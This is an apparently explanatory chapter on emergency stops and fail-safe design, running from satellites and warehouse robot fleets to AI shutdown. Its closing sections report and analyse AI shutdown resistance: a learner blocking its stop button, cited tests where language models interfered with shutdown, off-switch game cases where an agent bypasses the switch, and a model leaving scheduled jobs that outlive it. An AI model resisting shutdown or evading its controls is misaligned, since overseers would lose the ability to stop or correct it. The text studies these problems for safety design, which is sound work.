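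In August 2022 Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 again. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes the company's filing with the American communications regulator. The trouble began on 10 August, and engineers regained control on the 14th but lost it the next day. According to the filing, the payload would shut off automatically if it received no command by 31 August. SpaceNews (2022) reported that it shut down on that date. Intelsat said it had "muted" the payload, but Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributes the shutdown to the automatic design. The shutdown came exactly 21 days after the first failure, so the timer from 2011 was probably responsible.

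The payload stayed on for 256 days after the first loss of control and for 21 days after the second. But the timer controlled only the payload. The satellite continued to drift, so Intelsat still had to coordinate with other operators to avoid a collision.

### Springs, weights and permissions that lapse

The timer on Galaxy 15 needed a working computer to count the days, but a purely passive protection, such as a spring-applied brake, needs no program. The compressed spring already stores the energy to close the brake, so the brake closes if the battery, processor or cable is damaged. The same damage would prevent a software routine from applying a brake that needs power to close.

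Gravity can also run a protective process when a unit loses power. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in when the current stops. Some underwater robots carry a ballast weight on an electromagnet. If the robot loses power, the weight drops and the robot floats to the surface, where a ship can find it. Sinking would also stop the robot, but its owner would probably lose it.

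Passive devices fail in other ways. Rust can seize a spring, oil can make a brake slip, and a collision can bend the housing so that the brake can't close. Like other stops by absence, they can stop the robot when nothing is wrong. A spring also can't adapt to its surroundings, so it clamps the wheel whether the robot is in an empty aisle or on a level crossing.

A **lease**, which is a permission to operate that lapses unless it is renewed, extends the same principle to machines that communicate by messages. If the controller breaks down, it sends no renewals, and each robot stops when its lease runs out. Nobody has to detect the breakdown or send a stop command. But each robot still needs a part that measures the time and cuts the power, and damage can disable that part. A careful designer puts the lease timer in the independent watchdog, so that a frozen main program cannot extend its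 own permission.

The length of the lease determines how long a robot may continue unsupervised. With a ten-second lease, a robot moving at 2 m/s could travel 20 metres after its controller failed. A shorter lease reduces this distance but makes spurious stops more likely, as with a wireless heartbeat.

### A damaged unit's report about itself

A robot that has just hit a steel rack can run a self-test and send the result, but the result depends on parts that the collision may have damaged. If the collision bent both a wheel and the sensor that measures it, the sensor may report that the wheel is straight. A test can also miss a fault that its designer did not anticipate.

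Suppose half of all robots that hit a rack at speed have damaged brakes. The self-test detects 70% of this damage and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of sound robots. Of 200 such robots, 100 have damaged brakes, and 30 of these pass the test. Of the 100 sound robots, 99 pass. So 30 of the 129 robots that pass, or 23%, have damaged brakes.

Here a report of damage would be much better evidence, since 70 of the 71 robots that send one have the fault, but only because the collision had already made damage likely. On an ordinary day, with perhaps one damaged robot among 10,000, the same test would produce about 100 false reports and at most one true one. A designer who lets a single self-report stop other robots has to account for both situations.

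Outside observers can check a unit's condition without relying on its damaged parts. When Galaxy 15 stopped sending data about its own condition, its continued broadcasts showed that its batteries were still charged and that it was facing the right way. Hall describes an independent check with telescopes, which works because a satellite that keeps a steady orientation reflects sunlight in nearly the same pattern every night. A telescope in New Mexico with an aperture of only 28 centimetres recorded matching patterns from Galaxy 15 on four consecutive nights, confirming that its orientation was stable.

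On the night of 17 December, a larger telescope on Maui recorded two new flashes about 15 minutes after Galaxy 15 lost its orientation. Astronomers could tell the flashes were new because they had observed the satellite the night before. Hall also used Galaxy 12, an almost identical satellite, as a stand-in where older measurements of Galaxy 15 were too sparse. A warehouse operator could do the same by comparing a suspect robot's movements with its earlier movements or those of a properly working robot of the same model.

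### Failures that stay hidden

A protective device may also fail long before it is needed, and the fault can stay hidden until someone tests the device or needs it to work. Engineers call this a **latent failure**. For example, a brake that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until someone tries to close it. The communications satellite Galaxy IV was lost this way in 1998, when its main control processor failed and its backup turned out to have an earlier, undetected fault.

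Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides on reliability engineering, derive the chance that such a device fails when needed. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous failures that only a test would reveal, and $T$ the time between tests. If the device worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed by a time $t$ afterwards is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t,$$

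where the approximation holds as long as $\lambda t$ is small. The danger may arise at any moment between two tests, so the relevant figure is the average over the interval:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The factor of one half appears because a device that fails between two tests fails, on average, midway between them, and is out of action for the rest of the interval.

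If the device has a failure rate of one in a million per hour and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure is about 0.4%, which is within the IEC 61508 range for SIL 2. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average rises to about 4.3%, well outside that range. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that it no longer works has reached 8.4%.

In a warehouse with 1,000 robots of this kind, yearly testing would leave about four with an emergency stop that did not work at any given time. After ten years without tests, there would be about 84. The faulty robots might all still move packages normally, because ordinary work does not use the emergency stop.

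Good results can make testing seem unnecessary. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component with a failure rate of two per million hours. Tested once a year, it would pass about 56 tests on average before its first failure. An operator with a single machine might conclude that the tests are a waste of money, but an operator with 25 such components would find a failure about every two years.

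The formula assumes that a test reveals every hidden fault and that somebody then restores the device to full working order. Real tests are often less thorough. A technician may check that the emergency stop halts the robot on a level floor, but not that the brakes would hold it on a ramp. If a yearly test misses faults that account for one-tenth of the failure rate, and the device has been in service for ten years, the average over that period is about 0.8%, almost twice the figure for a perfect test.

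Finding a fault does not restore the protection either. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a safety valve in an undersea oil well, with a rate of eight failures per million hours. Its operator tests it every six months, and a repair takes a month because a rig has to come to the well. If the well keeps producing during repairs, it is unprotected for about 1.8% of the time because of failures not yet found, and for about another 0.6% because of repairs. Shutting the well down during repairs would remove the 0.6%. A warehouse operator can usually do the equivalent at little cost by taking the robot out of service.

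A second channel helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The average probability that both have failed is then $(\lambda T)^2/3$, which is less than 0.003% for yearly tests at the original rate. But some causes disable both at once. If these account for 10% of each channel's failures, they add about 0.04%, and the pair is only about ten times as reliable as a single channel. Galaxy 15 had two of the electronic units that handle commands, and Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reports that Intelsat concluded space weather had probably locked up both.

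### Idle AI models

A stored AI model can do less to protect anything than an unpowered robot, which may still have a spring or a raised weight that works without power. The model is only numbers in a file, and even on a fully powered server, a file can't detect danger, measure time or send a message.

A copy that is loaded but idle is only slightly different, because its weights aren't used in any calculation until a request arrives. The program that runs it can respond to a monitor's check or shut itself down after an hour without work, but it would do the same for any other model.

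Any dormant process for an idle model must therefore run in the systems around it. A **scheduler**, the program that starts and ends jobs on a group of computers, can refuse to start a copy or end a running one. A timer can shut down a copy at a set time, and an expiring lease can end its access to other systems.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to prepare payments overnight. A controller gives each copy of the model a digital credential that is valid for ten minutes, and the program around the copy renews it every three minutes. If that program freezes, the renewals stop, and within ten minutes the payment system starts to reject the credential and the scheduler ends the copy's process. The payment system and the scheduler use their own clocks, because a frozen program cannot time itself out. This limits further damage but does not reverse payments the bank has already sent.

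An idle model cannot restart itself or resist a shutdown. But a model that can run commands may have set up a scheduled job while it was active. The job is ordinary software, so it can run after every copy of the model has stopped, and it might start a new copy. An operator who wants to stop the model completely has to look for these jobs as well as running copies.

Damage to the weights also has to be detected from outside the model. When a program loads a model, it can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the value recorded when the file was known to be good. A mismatch reveals corruption before the model runs. Without that check, the only sign of damage may be worse answers, and the model's answer to whether it is damaged would depend on the same weights.

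If someone copies the weights to another computer, protections such as the scheduler, timers and leases stay behind, unless the chips themselves require a licence to run. The protections can also fail unnoticed, as when a company moves half of its copies to a new data centre and last year's shutdown script no longer reaches every server. The formula $\lambda T/2$ fits this case poorly because it assumes a steady failure rate, while a script tends to fail when somebody changes the system. Testing after each major change therefore makes more sense than relying on a yearly test.

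## How a stop can spread from one unit to a fleet

A routine that halts one damaged robot does not stop the other 999 in the warehouse, even if they have the same fault. Suppose engineers install new software on the whole fleet overnight, and in the morning one robot on a ramp detects that its brakes are closing too late. A stop can spread from that robot to the rest through a central command, a permission signal, a relay between neighbours or a vote. The choice of method matters most if the robot breaks down before it finishes sending its report.

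### A central command

In most fleets, a controller already sends the robots their tasks, so it can also send the stop.

1. The robot detects the fault and reports it to the controller.
2. The controller's software, or a person in the control room, decides whether to stop the fleet.
3. The controller sends every robot a stop command.
4. Each robot brakes and confirms that it has stopped.
5. The controller repeats the command to any robot that has not confirmed.

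Repeating the stop command matters in a large fleet. If each robot has a 1% chance of missing a command, about ten of 1,000 robots will miss the first one. After three attempts, the chance that at least one robot has missed all three is about one in 1,000, provided the losses are independent.

Mines with driverless trucks use this design. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), which a 2019 edition has replaced, requires a remote control centre to have an "all-stop" that halts every autonomous machine under the operator's control. If the risk assessment shows a need, the mine must also have a separate "remote stop", a mobile device that halts every machine within a set range. After either stop, no machine may move again until an operator intervenes. E&MJ's *Optimizing autonomous haulage* describes mines where other vehicles in the trucks' area also carry emergency stops that can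 pause the truck fleet.

If the robot stops working partway through its report, the controller receives only a fragment, which fails an error check. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a recommendation from the German car industry association, provides a partial remedy. When a robot connects, it leaves a "last will" message with the broker, the server that passes messages between robots and controller. If the robot's heartbeat to the broker stops, the broker publishes this message, which reports a broken connection. Because the robot wrote the message before it found the fault, the message can't tell the controller what went wrong. The controller stops the fleet only if its designers have programmed it to treat a lost connection as a danger.

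A controller failure is worse. If the controller crashes while sending the stop commands, some robots halt and the others carry on. VDA also specifies "best effort" delivery for commands that robots must carry out immediately, so the network does not resend a lost command. The recommendation is expressly not a safety standard, so a warehouse that uses it needs a separate system for emergency stops.

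### A permission signal

A permission signal extends the wireless heartbeat from one robot to a whole fleet.

1. A fixed transmitter continuously broadcasts a signal that allows the robots to move.
2. A receiver on each robot keeps the motors powered while the signal arrives.
3. To stop the fleet, a person or a program interrupts the signal.
4. Each receiver detects the gap and, after a set time, stops its robot.

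One commercial example is Jay RadioSafe, made by the German company Conductix-Wampfler for automated vehicles in factories and warehouses. Hoist Magazine reports that a dedicated safety transmitter continuously sends a signal and can stop an unlimited number of vehicles. There is no limit because the receivers don't have to send anything back.

The testing company TÜV Süd has certified the system to SIL 3 and performance level e. At the highest failure rate that level allows, 1,000 receivers running day and night would have about 0.9 dangerous failures a year, each leaving one robot without protection. A dangerous failure in the transmitter would be much less frequent but would affect every robot, for example if it kept sending permission after someone had pressed the stop button.

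Some stops need a delay so that vehicles do not come to rest in front of fire doors or on evacuation routes, and Conductix-Wampfler offers delayed stop commands for this purpose. Its sales brochure, *Jay RadioSafe Global Safety Stop System* (2020), adds that an operator can set a "stop pattern" for the fleet that leaves escape routes open. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels another ten metres during a five-second delay, so a delayed stop suits a fire alarm better than an emergency in which a person is lying in the robot's path.

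The brochure also advertises an instant restart of the entire fleet. This saves time after a false alarm, but someone must first check that every aisle is clear. Otherwise, robots throughout the building could start moving while people are in their way, just as a colleague could restart a packaging line while someone is reaching into it.

Large sites may need several transmitters. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) considers an emergency stop on a robot that drives from one radio cell into the next, as one signal weakens and the other strengthens. If the robot takes too long to switch signals, the gap can cause a spurious stop.

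When the robot with the late brakes stops working during its report, the transmitter keeps broadcasting and the other robots keep moving. Designers can change this by making the transmitter send permission to move only while it receives a heartbeat from every robot. The fleet then stops if any robot fails, even if the only problem is a flat battery. If the transmitter fails, all the robots stop.

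### A relay between neighbours

Robots can also pass on a stop without any central equipment.

1. The robot broadcasts a stop message that contains its identity and a number for the event.
2. Every robot that receives the message brakes and repeats it.
3. Their neighbours do the same, and robots ignore copies of a message they have already repeated.
4. The message stops spreading when every robot within reach has repeated it.

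If each unit has a radio range of 50 metres and takes a tenth of a second to repeat the stop message, the message crosses a one-kilometre site in about two seconds. A robot at the far end moving at 2 m/s travels about four metres before it begins to brake.

If the first robot fails while sending a warning, a single neighbour that has received the complete message can still spread it to every robot within reach, but if no neighbour has, no other robot is warned. A short message is more likely to get through in full. Smart meters, for example, send shortened packets when they lose power.

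A relay doesn't depend on a controller that could fail, but this also means no controller can check the report, so one false message stops the fleet. A robot that is asleep or out of range won't receive the message. Stopped robots must also keep their radios on to pass the message along, or the first ones to stop would leave a gap that it cannot cross.

### A quorum vote

A **quorum** is the number of separate units that must agree to an action before it happens. Their vote determines only whether to stop, so one of the other designs must carry the stop to the fleet.

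1. The robot sends a report to a counter, which may be the controller or a program running on every robot.
2. Other robots check for the same fault, for instance by testing their own brakes, and send their reports.
3. The counter adds up the reports from different robots that arrive within a set time.
4. If the total reaches the quorum, the counter triggers the fleet-wide stop.

If the first robot stops working before its report is complete, its vote does not count. The fleet still stops if enough other robots report the fault, but if the missing vote would have been the deciding one, the fleet keeps running. The counter also needs a deadline, or it could wait forever for a vote that never arrives.

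### When one failure should stop every unit

The argument for a fleet-wide trigger is that the units share software. If one robot brakes late on a ramp, the others may have the same fault but not have shown it yet because they have not driven down one.

Let $q$ be the probability that the other units share the fault. Let $H$ be the harm to expect from them before repair if they do, and $C$ the cost of stopping them. Stopping the whole fleet is worthwhile if

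$$qH > C.$$

The cost includes lost work and any harm from the stop itself, such as driverless cars blocking an ambulance.

Suppose that a shared brake fault would cause one accident per 100,000 robot-hours, that an average accident does $2 million of harm, and that a repair takes 24 hours. If 1,000 robots with the fault kept running during the repair, they would have 0.24 expected accidents, so $H$ is $480,000. If keeping the warehouse idle for 24 hours costs $120,000, a stop is worthwhile when $q$ is above 25%. Engineers who find a cracked brake pad might put $q$ at 2% and let the other robots keep working. If the brakes began closing late just after a software update, the engineers might put $q$ at 50% and stop the fleet.

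In this example, a shared fault would cost $20 per robot-hour in accidents and keeping the robot idle would cost $5 per robot-hour, so neither the size of the fleet nor the length of the repair affects the threshold. The threshold changes if a stop has a large fixed cost, such as a traffic jam that takes hours to clear, or if only some robots run the new software and the operator can stop just those.

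The hardest quantity to estimate is $q$, especially for software that nobody has used before. A second failure helps a great deal. Suppose the engineers have put $q$ at 2%, and a second robot's brakes fail later the same day. If they believe that coincidence would produce a second failure on 1% of days, but a shared fault would produce one on half of them, Bayes' rule gives a new value of

$$q = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.5.$$

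The second failure raised the probability from well below the 25% threshold to well above it. This jump is the best argument for requiring a quorum when a single report is weak evidence.

### False alarms

The calculation above assumes that the robots' brakes failed. But an alarm may be false, and a fleet has many units that can raise one. ManufacturingTomorrow (2017) describes a system in which up to five workers carry linked stop buttons, any of which can stop the machine. When a worker presses one, the system notifies the others and identifies the button. This makes a false alarm easy to trace among five people, but a fleet may have 1,000 robots raising alarms automatically.

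Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. A single robot would do so about once in 27 years. But if any robot can stop the fleet, the probability of a false stop on a given day is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%,$$

which comes to about 35 days a year.

A quorum of two reduces this sharply. If the fleet stops only when at least two robots raise an alarm on the same day, the probability is

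$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}-1000 \times 0.0001 \times (1-0.0001)^{999} \approx 0.5\%,$$

or 1.7 days a year. Counting only alarms in the same hour or minute reduces it further.

All of this assumes the alarms are independent. In a real warehouse, low sun through the loading doors might dazzle the cameras of two robots at once. The fleet produces 36.5 false alarms a year. If 5% of them have a cause that also triggers an alarm in a second robot at the same moment, about 1.8 false stops a year remain, no matter how narrow the time window is.

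| Condition for stopping the fleet | False stops a year, independent alarms | False stops a year, 5% with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 35 | 35 |
| Two alarms in the same day | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Two in the same hour | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Two in the same minute | 0.001 | 1.8 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from requiring a second alarm. Narrowing the window below an hour adds almost no further benefit and increases the risk of missing a real fault that two robots detect at different times.

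Raising the quorum to three or four helps if the shared cause affects only two robots, but not if a software update makes every robot's self-test report a fault that isn't there. Requiring different kinds of evidence, such as one alarm from a robot's brake sensor and another from a fixed camera, protects better because the same cause is less likely to trigger false alarms in both.

### What a quorum misses

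With a quorum of two, the fleet cannot respond to a danger that only one robot detects. If only one robot is in the aisle where a rack is about to collapse, there will be no second report, however good that robot's sensors are.

The loss is smaller when several robots are near the danger. Suppose each has a 90% chance of detecting it, independently of the others.

| Robots near the danger | Missed if one alarm is enough | Missed if two are needed |
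|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% |

This calculation does not use the number of robots in the fleet. A warehouse may have 1,000 robots, but only those close enough to detect the danger can report it.

A quorum therefore suits faults that many units can check for in themselves, such as a software error. It works poorly for a collapsing rack, but that seldom requires stopping the entire fleet. The robot that detects the collapse can stop itself and warn nearby robots without a vote.

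### Units that send false reports

A broken sensor or an attacker may make a robot send false reports. Computer scientists call such units dishonest, whatever the cause. If up to $f$ units may be dishonest, it takes reports from $f+1$ different units to guarantee that at least one comes from an honest unit, because $f$ reports could all be false.

The reports need digital signatures so that one robot cannot vote several times under different identities. A signature shows which unit sent a report, but not whether the report is true. An honest robot can still send a false report if bright light blinds its camera, so the $f+1$ rule does not replace the protection against false alarms.

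Dishonest units can also stay silent when there is a real danger, so at least $f+1$ honest units must witness it to supply all $f+1$ reports themselves. With the $f$ dishonest units, that makes at least $2f+1$ witnesses. To tolerate two dishonest robots, for example, a fleet needs three matching reports and at least five robots in a position to observe the danger. Five are enough only if all three honest robots detect the danger and their reports arrive.

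### Why silence is ambiguous

If a robot fails before it can report the failure, the other robots can detect only that its messages have stopped. A crash, a congested network or a slow processor could each cause this, and they look the same from outside.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach the same yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop, if even one of them may crash without warning. The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives, but with no limit on how long it may take, and that the computers have no synchronised clocks.

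The proof calls a situation undecided if both outcomes are still possible, and has two steps.

1. **Some starting situation is undecided.** Imagine that every starting situation fixed the outcome in advance. Some would lead to "stop" and others to "continue". Change one computer's initial vote at a time to get from one kind to the other. At some point, a single vote changes the outcome. But if the computer with that vote is dead from the start, the others cannot know how it would have voted, so they must decide the same way in both situations. This contradicts the assumption.
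2. **The group can remain undecided.** Suppose that delivering one particular message would always settle the matter. The outcome would then depend on what a single computer does next. But the others must be able to decide without that computer, because it may be dead, and if it is only slow, its next step could still point to the opposite outcome. This is also a contradiction, so there is always some order of events that delivers the message and leaves the group undecided.

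Repeating the second step gives an endless sequence in which no computer dies, every message arrives, and nobody ever decides.

Fischer and colleagues point out that such problems can still have practical solutions under more realistic assumptions about timing. A warehouse has clocks, and its messages usually arrive in milliseconds, so the controller can treat a robot as failed if it hasn't heard from it for two seconds. But that limit is a guess about how slow the network can be, and the controller will wrongly treat a working robot as failed if its message takes 2.1 seconds.

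Chandra and Toueg (1996) worked out how a group can reach a decision despite such mistakes in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. In one of their methods, each computer regularly sends an "is-alive" message. If a message is overdue, the receiver adds the sender to a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, the receiver removes the sender from the list and waits longer next time.

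Chandra and Toueg judge a failure detector by its completeness and its accuracy. Completeness means that it eventually flags every crashed computer, and accuracy limits how often it flags a working one. A detector could achieve completeness alone by always flagging every computer, or accuracy alone by never flagging any. Chandra and Toueg show that a group can reach agreement even if its detector never stops making mistakes. This requires that a majority of the computers keep working and that, after some point, at least one of those is never flagged.

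If the detector performs worse than this, the computers may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions. That is reasonable for a database, which can wait. A fleet of robots keeps moving while it waits, so its designers may prefer to make "stop" the result whenever a vote misses its deadline, even if that causes more spurious stops.

With a longer waiting time, the detector flags fewer working robots as dead but takes longer to detect a robot that has died. The wireless heartbeat has the same trade-off.

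Another solution is to stop any unit suspected of having crashed, which makes the suspicion true. Chandra and Toueg mention Isis, a system for groups of computers that forces a wrongly suspected computer to crash itself. A fleet can do this with leases, which are time-limited permissions to move. The controller stops renewing a silent robot's lease, waits for it to expire, and only then sends another robot into the same aisle. This does not show whether the silent robot has crashed, but the robot should be stationary either way, provided its timer and brakes work.

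VDA's rule for withdrawn permissions is more cautious. If the controller revokes a robot's access to a zone, it must treat that access as still valid until the robot confirms the change, so a lost message cannot cause the controller to treat an occupied zone as empty.

### When the connection fails

A robot that loses its connection cannot tell whether its controller is sending a stop command. If robots are set to stop whenever they lose contact, every network outage stops all the robots it disconnects, but if they are set to keep running, the kill switch cannot stop them until the connection returns.

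The first option can stop the fleet often, even with a good network. A network that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and if those hours consist of one-minute outages, the fleet stops about 526 times. If one event, such as a fire, both endangers people and destroys the network, the second option fails when a stop is most needed.

Most practical designs fall between the two. Under the VDA recommendation, a robot that loses contact drives to the end of the stretch of route that the controller has already released, then stops. If the controller has released 30 metres and the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, it can keep moving for at most 20 seconds after losing contact. Releasing shorter stretches reduces this time but, like shorter leases, causes more unnecessary stops.

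For some zones, the robot must also request permission to enter, which the controller can grant as a lease. If the lease runs out while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on what the site's designer chose for that zone. Stopping is the default. Leaving makes more sense in front of a fire door, and continuing may be safest where a stationary robot would block others.

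*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, sets a general standard that a mine with driverless machines should be at least as safe as one with human drivers, even when the machines lose communications. It also calls for emergency procedures that can isolate all or part of the autonomous area.

Designers must also decide what happens when the connection returns. IEC's (2017) standard for wireless machine controls distinguishes emergency stops from general safe stops and automatic stops. The type of stop can determine whether a machine may restart by itself. The EU's Machinery Regulation, for example, allows this after some stops but not after an emergency stop.

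*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (DMIRS, 2021), from Western Australia's mine safety regulator, shows how dangerous it can be to confuse these kinds of stop. A communications trailer failed at a mine with driverless haul trucks, and two trucks stopped. Staff believed that both had lost contact and could not resume driving, so they sent two operators to board them. They also gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area.

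In fact, the two trucks were still connected. They had stopped because vehicles near them had lost contact, and the system projected a "safety bubble" around those vehicles that the trucks could not enter. When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, its bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off under their previous commands, just as the operators were about to board. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

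A fault in one group of vehicles had stopped others that were working properly, although nobody had sent a stop command. The stop then ended without anyone deciding to end it. ISO's all-stop would have kept the trucks stationary until an operator intervened, but these trucks were only waiting for an obstacle to clear. People walking towards the trucks could tell the difference only from the mode lights, which the operators did not check. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication failures may have made the operators less alert to the danger. If so, frequent mass stops create a safety risk that isn't measured by counting lost working hours.

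## Whether a learning machine will leave its stop button alone

The driverless trucks in Western Australia drove off because their control system followed rules that an engineer could have read beforehand. Other machines learn part of their behaviour through **reinforcement learning**. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. If being stopped reduces its reward, it may learn to favour actions that prevent stops.

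Suppose a warehouse robot scores one point per parcel and moves 20 parcels an hour. In one hour out of five, somebody presses its stop button and it scores nothing, so it loses an average of four points an hour. One day it happens to leave a pallet where it blocks access to the button. If keeping the pallet there slows the robot and reduces its score by only two points an hour, the robot scores more than before, so the program repeats the move more often. The program can learn this without an instinct for self-preservation or a concept of a button.

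The same reasoning applies to almost any task, because a machine that is off cannot finish it. But Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a machine might still let people turn it off, because another of its goals, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh the benefit of staying on.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some language models interfered with shutdown in tests, even when explicitly told not to. Thorstad cautions that the test task involved no serious harm, and that clearer instructions stopped three leading models from interfering in a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team.

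### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot could have a reason of its own to leave the button alone. Their model has one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off

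Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, more than either alternative.

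Waiting is better because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human is infallible, waiting is at least as good as the other choices, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

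$$0.6\,(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4\,e \times 20 = 6 - 14e.$$

This stops being better than switching off once $e$ reaches 3/7, or about 43%. That leaves a lot of room for error, but the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an infallible human | Waiting is best if the human's error rate is below |
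|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better, equal at 0% |

Above the limit, the robot at 60% switches itself off, but the more confident robots act without permission. This is sometimes the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's decisions are more reliable than the toddler's. But a car with a faulty program could wrongly rate a competent adult's decisions as less reliable than its own.

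Designers might make the robot very unsure of itself. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthens its incentive to keep the switch but makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at judging which actions are worth proposing. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Wrong beliefs and missing information

People need a stop button mainly when something in the program is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch game assumes the opposite, since the robot's uncertainty has to be about the right things. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game.)

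In Carey's example, a robot can do a safe task worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates +54 for the risky task in bad conditions. It then prefers the risky task whatever the human advises, and it ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping.

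The error and the bad conditions coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average, whatever instructions she gives.

Carey then changes the program so that a shutdown instruction overrides the robot's own choice. The human can now recommend the safe task and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the instruction has no effect on one route to the risky task, a faulty robot takes that route and the losses return.

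Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve the problem. A large reward makes even a properly working robot shut down instead of doing its job. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down, the robot is indifferent, so any small advantage in avoiding the button can lead the robot to avoid it.

Even a program without errors may have reason to bypass the switch if the human lacks some of its information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an AI assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

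| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should approve only when she has the new system, because the average payoff is then +2, compared with −1 when she has the old one. The average over all four cases is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The pair does better if the assistant asks about new-system code but runs old-system code without asking, where the worst outcome is only −1. This raises the average to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. The best plan therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though both parties reason perfectly.

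One possible solution is to give the human more information. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. But in some of their examples, making the human better informed without sharing everything, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, leads the assistant to defer less often than before.

Another reply is to specify when deference is safe. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of the off-switch kind shuts down appropriately if certain conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. In a factory, the person at the button has often noticed something the robot has not, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller. The proof does not cover such cases, though they are one of the main reasons for having a stop button.

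In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They also acknowledge that if the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

The off-switch game analyses a single decision, but a robot in training may be stopped thousands of times. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's outdoor trips, and a person then shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, an outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

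Orseau and Armstrong call a learning program **safely interruptible** if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. It should end up behaving as though nobody will stop it again, however often people have stopped it before. The program then has no reason to avoid the button or to seek it out.

Whether a program has this property depends on how it learns. **Q-learning**, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

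$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The term with "max" is the value of the best action available next, even if an operator forces the robot to do something else. A similar method, **Sarsa**, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced one.

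If the forced stop counts as the robot's own action, Q-learning still values the outdoor job at 1, while Sarsa lowers the value to about 0.5.

| Learning method | What it uses to judge a step | Response to interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | Ignores them |
| Sarsa | The action actually taken next | Adapts to them |
| Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's variant | An action the program would have chosen without the interruption | Ignores them |
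| Evolution strategies | The total reward of a whole trial | Adapts to them |

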